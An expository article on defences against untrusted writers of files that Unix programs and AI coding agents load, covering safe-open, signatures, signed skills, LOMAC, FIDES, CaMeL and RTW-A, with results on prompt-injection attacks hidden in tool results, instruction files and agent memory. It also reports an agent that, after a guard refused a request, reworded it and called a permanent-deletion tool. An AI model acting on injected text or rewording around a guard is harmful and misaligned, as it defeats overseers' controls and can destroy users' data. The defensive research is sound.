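Prompt Security, a company that sells protection for AI tools, partly blames the AGENTS.md format. The specification has no security model and no guidance for harness developers on handling files from untrusted sources. Better guidance might help, but a text format can't enforce it, because the harness decides which files to load and what the agent may do afterwards.

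## What tests show about the defences

A defender can limit what a file's writers gain in three main ways: by stopping untrusted parties from changing or redirecting the file, by checking its content before a process loads it, or by reducing the process's authority after it reads something untrusted. Researchers have tested examples of each, and all the tested defences leave some writers in place.

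### Opening files without following planted links

Chari and colleagues designed *safe-open*, a replacement for the standard Unix way of opening a file. It blocks attacks like the one on the mail program, in which a user's link turns a message for root into a change to the list of accounts. It looks up a path one directory at a time:

1. The lookup starts at the root directory in safe mode.
2. At each directory, safe-open checks the owner and permissions. The directory is unsafe if a group or everyone can write to it, or if it belongs to anyone except root and the user the process runs as.
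3. As long as every directory has been safe, safe-open follows symbolic links and accepts `..`, which means the parent directory.
4. After the first unsafe directory, it refuses symbolic links and `..` for the rest of the path. It also refuses to open a file with more than one *hard link*, which is an ordinary directory entry for the file.

A name is safe for a user if only that user and root can redirect it. Safe-open guarantees that if a file has a safe name, it will never open the file through an unsafe one. The proof has two cases. If the file has several hard links, an unsafe name puts the lookup into unsafe mode, and step 4 refuses the file. If it has only one link, a single chain of directories leads from the root to the file, and all of them are safe. A lookup that visits an unsafe directory has left this chain and can return only through a symbolic link or `..`, which step 4 also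 refuses.

The proof assumes that the same disk doesn't appear at both a safe and an unsafe place in the directory tree. A shared network disk can break this assumption.

Safe-open would have refused few requests in the researchers' tests on Fedora, Ubuntu and FreeBSD. It would have refused some from FreeBSD's manual reader, which opened files with several hard links in directories that belonged to a special account, and some from Fedora's desktop software, which followed links in a group-writable directory. The production web server was the main problem, because its administrators used links in their shared directories to reach the same scripts from different places.

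For such sites, Chari and colleagues describe a looser version that follows the links, then refuses the file if it also has a safe name. They report that safe-open would have stopped all 177 link-related vulnerabilities published since January 2008. Their system-wide tests never enforced a refusal, so the tests don't show how programs would have handled one.

Safe-open would not stop the technician who replaces the backup program's settings file. The replacement is an ordinary file with one hard link and no safe name, so safe-open opens it even though the directory is unsafe. Safe-open prevents people from changing a protected file by redirecting a privileged program's output, but not from putting a new file where the program looks. Chari and colleagues call running programs from unsafe directories "a minefield" and leave a policy for it to future work.

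### Programs that check the path themselves

Rejecting the technician's file requires checking who controls the path. Chari and colleagues cite `can-trust`, a library function that Bishop introduced in 1995. It determines whether an untrusted user could change which file a pathname leads to. If the backup program called `can-trust` before loading its settings, it could detect the technician's access to the directory and refuse to start. However, one carelessly set permission would then stop the nightly backup.

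Most programs with such checks have checks that suit only their own situation. The Postfix mail system, for example, refuses to open a mailbox that is a symbolic link or has several hard links. That works in the mail directory but would not work as a general rule, because an attacker could make any file unusable by adding a hard link to it, and could still redirect a directory higher up the path.

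Another difficulty is that a program that checks a name and then uses it may end up using a different file if someone replaces the file in between. Google describes such a bug in `tmpreaper`, a utility that tested for a separate disk by trying to rename a path in `/tmp` to a place inside itself. The kernel looked up the path twice, and between the lookups an attacker could replace the file there with a link to the directory of scheduled jobs. The kernel would then move the attacker's file into that directory, and root would later run it.

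Chari and colleagues conclude that it is unrealistic to expect every developer to avoid these mistakes and that the operating system should provide the protection.

### Sealing an agent's files against the agent

An AI agent can write its own instructions. Zha and Wang address this in RTW-A, a set of defences against text that persists in an agent's files. One part seals the files that define the agent's identity and policies, so that the agent can't write to them while it runs and they can be changed only through a trusted channel, such as a signed update from an administrator. In a test on one framework, manipulated agents tried to overwrite these files and the harness blocked them.

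Existing products often lack this protection, as the attacks by Li and colleagues on Cline and Gemini CLI showed.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that keeps its own settings outside the agent's workspace. When an agent tries to change a protected memory file, the guard refuses the write and saves the text as a draft, which an operator can approve. The protection depends on how carefully the operator reads the drafts.

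Sealing a file removes the agent from the file's writers, along with everyone whose text the agent has read. If Nora's company sealed her project's instruction file, a web page could no longer change it through her agent. Her team could still edit the file, and the publisher of the database skill could still update the skill. The memory file can't be sealed this way because the agent has to be able to write to it.

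### Hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short value that software computes from a file's content. Changing the file almost certainly changes the hash, so a loader that stores the hash of an approved version can reject every other version, whoever wrote it. A *digital signature* ties the content to a key. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

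The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture applies these methods to ordinary files. It can hash a file before a process uses it and add the hash to a log that another computer can inspect. In a stricter mode, the kernel refuses files that don't match a stored hash or a valid signature. The administrator's policy determines which files are covered, so the kernel doesn't check a settings file outside the policy.

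A signature replaces the question of who can write a file with the question of who can sign it. Let $K$ be everyone who can use an accepted signing key, and $T$ everyone who can change the list of accepted keys or the program that checks signatures. The parties who can get new content accepted are then

$$W_{\text{signed}}=K\cup T$$

Other people with write access can still damage the file so that it won't load. They may also be able to restore an old version with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. On the backup server, signing achieves nothing if the technician has a signing key. If an administrator signs every change, the technician is no longer on the list, but the administrator has to read each change and understand its effects.

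A file can be authentic and still harmful. When the maintainer of `event-stream` handed publishing rights to an attacker, the attacker became the package's legitimate publisher and could have properly signed the malicious version. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes the same point about agent memory, where a tamper-evident format can reveal that an entry has changed but not whether its content is harmful.

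### Signed and audited skills

Signing for skills is still at an early stage. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* listed a signing protocol as future work in March 2026.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a list of trusted signers, with a limit on how much trust each signer's skills can receive. The harness locks the list and loads the skills before it reads any outside input, and it accepts no new skills until it restarts. If a harness treated subagent definitions the same way, it would ignore any that an agent wrote during a session.

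*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a certificate that contains a hash of all an agent's skills. If the skills change, the agent loses access. The hash deliberately excludes memories and preferences, so anyone who can write them remains in the trusted computing base. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, such as its name, version and interface, so the vendor could change the code without changing the hash.

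The most extensive test comes from Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*. In their system, SIGIL, auditors vote on each skill before it enters a registry that reveals any later change. Whenever an agent loads a skill, a verification program compares it with the approved record and applies the permissions that the auditors approved. The researchers tested the system on 1,079 real skills:

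| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful or misleading content in a submitted skill | 97.6% accuracy |
| The publisher changes a skill after approval | 95.1% accuracy |
| Somebody changes the copy on the user's machine | 100% accuracy |
| Skills that are harmful only in combination | 90.2% mitigated |

The perfect score is for detecting changes to the local copy, the one problem that a hash alone can solve, because any change produces a mismatch. Deciding whether a skill is harmful in the first place takes judgment, and the auditors approved some malicious skills, with a false-negative rate of 1.5%.

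Speed is not a serious obstacle. Fetching a skill's record took 52 to 158 milliseconds on average, depending on the type of registry, and the local check added less than half a millisecond.

SIGIL moves trust from each skill's publisher to the auditors and the developers of the verification program. Shen and colleagues assume that honest auditors hold a majority of the reputation-weighted votes. Accuracy remained stable when 20% to 40% of the auditors colluded.

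More simply, Nora's company could review the database skill once and accept only that version's hash. The publisher's changes would then reach Nora only after somebody approved them, so she would also have to wait for useful fixes.

### LOMAC lowers processes on Linux

A defender who can't avoid untrusted content can limit what a process does after reading it. Fraser's LOMAC did this by applying the low-water mark to Linux with two integrity levels. It assigned every file a level using 25 pathname rules and treated all network connections as low. A process that read low data fell to the low level, and from then on it couldn't change high files or signal high processes, even as root.

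LOMAC would have broken the chain of startup files that Baldwin found at MIT. Dick's session would have fallen to the low level as soon as it read the startup file in his home directory, so commands planted there couldn't have replaced the password file in `/etc`. But Dick couldn't have used that session for his own administrative work in `/etc` either.

The slowdown depended on the workload. Building a Linux kernel took 3.1% longer, while the effect on a web server was too small to measure. Starting programs was 16.4% slower and copying files was between 2.8% and 9.5% slower, though Fraser had not yet optimised the code.

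The evidence that people could work with LOMAC is informal. Fraser reinstalled it on a colleague's workstation and forgot to mention it, and the colleague didn't notice for 11 days. The colleague was an experienced user but used the machine only lightly during that time.

The version of LOMAC Fraser tested had important gaps. It treated all temporary files as low, which prevented programs such as the compiler `gcc` from working at the high level. A process could also get around LOMAC by mapping a file into memory and changing it there. DragonFly BSD's *mac lomac.4*, a manual page for a related system, describes a way to soften the demotion by starting a program at a lower level but letting it rise again.

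LOMAC also restricts only changes. If the backup program fell to the low level after reading the technician's settings, it could no longer overwrite system programs, but it could still copy everyone's private mail to a folder that any user can open.

### FIDES and CaMeL track what an agent reads

Designers of similar defences for AI agents usually track secrecy as well as integrity. Many test their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. Its attacks are hidden in the content that tools return.

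FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels the agent's context according to everything the model has read. Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels of the context and of the values passed to the tool. The harness can also store an untrusted value in a variable that the model can't read, so that the context keeps its label.

Reading a file lowers the context's integrity level, which blocks most of the banking tasks that start with one, such as scheduling a payment. A model can also lower the level by mistake, as one did in a chat task when it requested a list of channels even though the user had already named the right one. Better models make fewer such mistakes. In the travel tasks, FIDES completed 68% with OpenAI's o1 and 41% with the older GPT-4o.

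In CaMeL, according to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a privileged model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any untrusted content. A second model reads that content but can't change the program. Each value carries a record of its origin and permitted recipients, and the harness checks this record against each tool's policy.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. Attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time, compared with about half the time for one model without a defence. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed between a quarter and two thirds of the tasks, depending on the model.

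CaMeL also adds running time and work for developers. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, because it writes longer programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before the output exists, so developers must describe the format of every tool's results in advance, though only once for each set of tools.

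### The cost of checking labels

Girrens and Wang measured the cost of the label checks separately. In their system, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs and never reads the results. A checker then rejects the plan if untrusted data could influence an action that requires trusted data. They split the AgentDojo tasks into several requests, so that later ones depended on stored results from earlier ones:

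| What the planning model reads | Label checks | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions and stored values | off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Tool descriptions only | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Tool descriptions only | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Neither | off | 12.6% | 0.0% |

Turning on the checks prevented almost no additional attacks and reduced the share of tasks completed by 27 percentage points. Nearly all the protection in this test came from planning before reading. The checks still have a purpose, because a correct plan to pay an invoice can send the money to an account number that the attacker wrote on the invoice. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack barely tests delayed dangers of this kind.

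The last row shows the effect of also excluding the developers who write the tool descriptions. Without those descriptions, the model planned with imaginary tools, and about three quarters of the plans failed because the system couldn't match those tools to real ones. The tests used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But many of the rejected tasks needed outside information, and would still need it with a stronger model.

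These results provide little evidence about attacks in instruction files or skills, because AgentDojo puts its attacks in tool results. A coding agent needs its project's instruction file when it plans. If CaMeL's privileged model received that file, anyone who can edit the file could influence the plan.

Text stored between runs is a further problem. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels when a run ends, and according to *ClawMMU*, CaMeL checks the values passed to tools only within a single run. If an agent saves an attacker's note in an ordinary memory file, it can read the note back the following week with no record of where it came from.

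### Why turning off permissions was not enough

Zha and Wang tested whether ordinary permissions could stop planted text that persists in an agent's files and spreads to other agents. They used four settings on one framework:

| Permissions | Text persisted | Text spread |
|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | yes | yes |
| No messaging | yes | no |
| No file writing | no | yes |
| Minimal | no | no |

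The minimal setting stopped both effects but prevented the agent from doing its normal work. Zha and Wang conclude that permissions can't distinguish a legitimate use of a tool from one that an attacker caused.

The results support a narrower conclusion because each setting turned file writing on or off for the whole agent. No setting let the agent edit its project while blocking writes to the files that load automatically. Sealing those files is also a kind of permission, and it does exactly this.

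### RTW-A and its theorem

For files that the agent has to write, RTW-A uses labels that last between sessions. The harness marks a file as tainted if its current version came from outside or from a session that had read untrusted content. For each file $f$, the order of exposed reads $R_f^{\uparrow}$ and tainted writes $W_f$ must fit the pattern

$$(R_f^{\uparrow})^{*}\,W_f^{*}$$

The star means "any number of times". The agent may read the file and then write to it, but it may not read the file into its context after a tainted write. The harness enforces this with the rule

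$$\text{Tainted}(f)\wedge R^{\uparrow}(f)\wedge \text{HighCap}\Rightarrow \text{deny}$$

where HighCap means that the agent can still take high-risk actions. Opaque reads, which return only a limited result, remain possible.

A web page needs different treatment because the agent may never have written it to a file. RTW-A lets the agent read the page, then marks the session as contaminated. The harness then refuses high-risk actions or asks for approval until somebody resets the context or a check outside the model clears it.

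Zha and Wang's theorem is that an attacker's text cannot then complete the sequence of a tainted write, an exposed read and a high-risk action. The harness denies the read if the text returns through a file, and denies the action if the text arrives directly from outside.

The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- *Complete mediation*: every exposed read and every high-risk action passes through the harness's checks.
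- *Conservative labelling*: everything a contaminated session writes counts as tainted, and the model can't remove the label.
- *Lasting labels*: a label stays with the file across sessions, even if the file's name changes.
- *A trusted start*: the system can tell at the beginning which files are clean.

Given these assumptions, the conclusion follows almost directly from the rules, so the hard part is building a harness that satisfies the assumptions. Complete mediation requires knowing every context source, and even CORA missed some. An agent with a shell can also start programs that read and write files without going through the harness. Zha and Wang acknowledge that such systems would need enforcement by the operating system or a container. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the guard could block actions in one harness but only record them in another.

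The proof also assumes that every high-risk action in a contaminated session is denied. The full design allows some of these actions if a person approves them, so approving the wrong request can complete the attack.

Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on one of their three frameworks. They report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and that agents could still read files, update memory and send messages. But they don't say how many trials they ran, and they haven't published the effect on speed. They also reused the attacks from their earlier experiments, so the test doesn't show how RTW-A would perform against an attacker who knows its rules.

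### Whether ordinary memory survives

RTW-A splits long-term memory into two stores. The agent can put anything in the first, which never loads automatically. An entry moves to the second, trusted store only if it has an approved format, comes from a permitted source and stays within limits on scope, authority and lifetime. The harness rejects commands and free-form instructions for future sessions. Zha and Wang accept that this may make memory less expressive.

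The loss could be large for a coding agent. Suppose Nora's agent discovers that the tests fail unless the database is running. It would naturally write the note "start the database before running the tests", but the harness rejects instructions like this. A developer could add a field for services that the tests need, though somebody would have to anticipate every such field. The agent also opens web pages and outside packages in most sessions, so most of its notes would count as tainted.

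Zhang and colleagues' guard compares the content of an agent's actions with material from recorded sources. It refused at least once in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. It also missed an attack in a simulated mailbox. After the guard refused a request, the agent reworded the request and called the tool for permanent deletion.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a small coding assistant. When a web page falsely claimed that the project had moved to a different database, a simple memory accepted the claim every time, while one that limited trust by source never did. When the same claim arrived through a trusted tool, the source-limited memory accepted it every time unless the system traced the claim back to the web page. The source-limited memory also ignored a true correction from a low-trust source and gave a wrong answer where the simple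 memory was right.

More precise labels could save some useful notes. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory separately, because one label for a whole session is safe but impractical for interactive agents. However, an attacker could blur which source a memory came from to get it a better label than it should have. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* explains that precise labelling is hard because labels can get lost when models paraphrase and combine what they read.

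Other defences require the user's approval before the system trusts a memory. In *PerMIT* (2026), untrusted memory becomes trusted only after the system displays the exact text and the user accepts it. *ClawMMU* treats everything the model writes as untrusted until the owner approves it, either directly or in advance. If the owner later discovers that a source was malicious, the system stops trusting every memory derived from it. *ClawMMU*'s developers have not yet built it, and they plan to measure how often it would need the owner's approval.

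That number matters because people tire of approving things. If Nora's agent proposed five notes a day, she would have to judge 1,000 of them in 200 working days. Developers already tend to accept a harness's one-time trust prompt without reading it. Short facts in fixed fields would probably remain usable under strict labelling, but the free-form notes that coding agents keep today would remain usable only if users approved many of them.

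### A public list of context sources

Sealing, verifying or labelling context sources requires identifying them first. Li and colleagues propose that vendors publish a *context manifest*, modelled on the component lists that some software companies provide. It would name every source that a harness can load, with its role, scope and loading rules.

For Nora's agent, a manifest would supply most of the table of context sources, but not the column of writers, because the writers depend on the permissions on her machine, the members of her team and the publishers of the skills she has installed. The vendor would also have to update the manifest with each version. For example, a manifest for Claude Code from before September 2026 would have omitted AGENTS.md.

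A manifest doesn't remove any writers, but it would save an auditor from having to work out the list of sources by hand.
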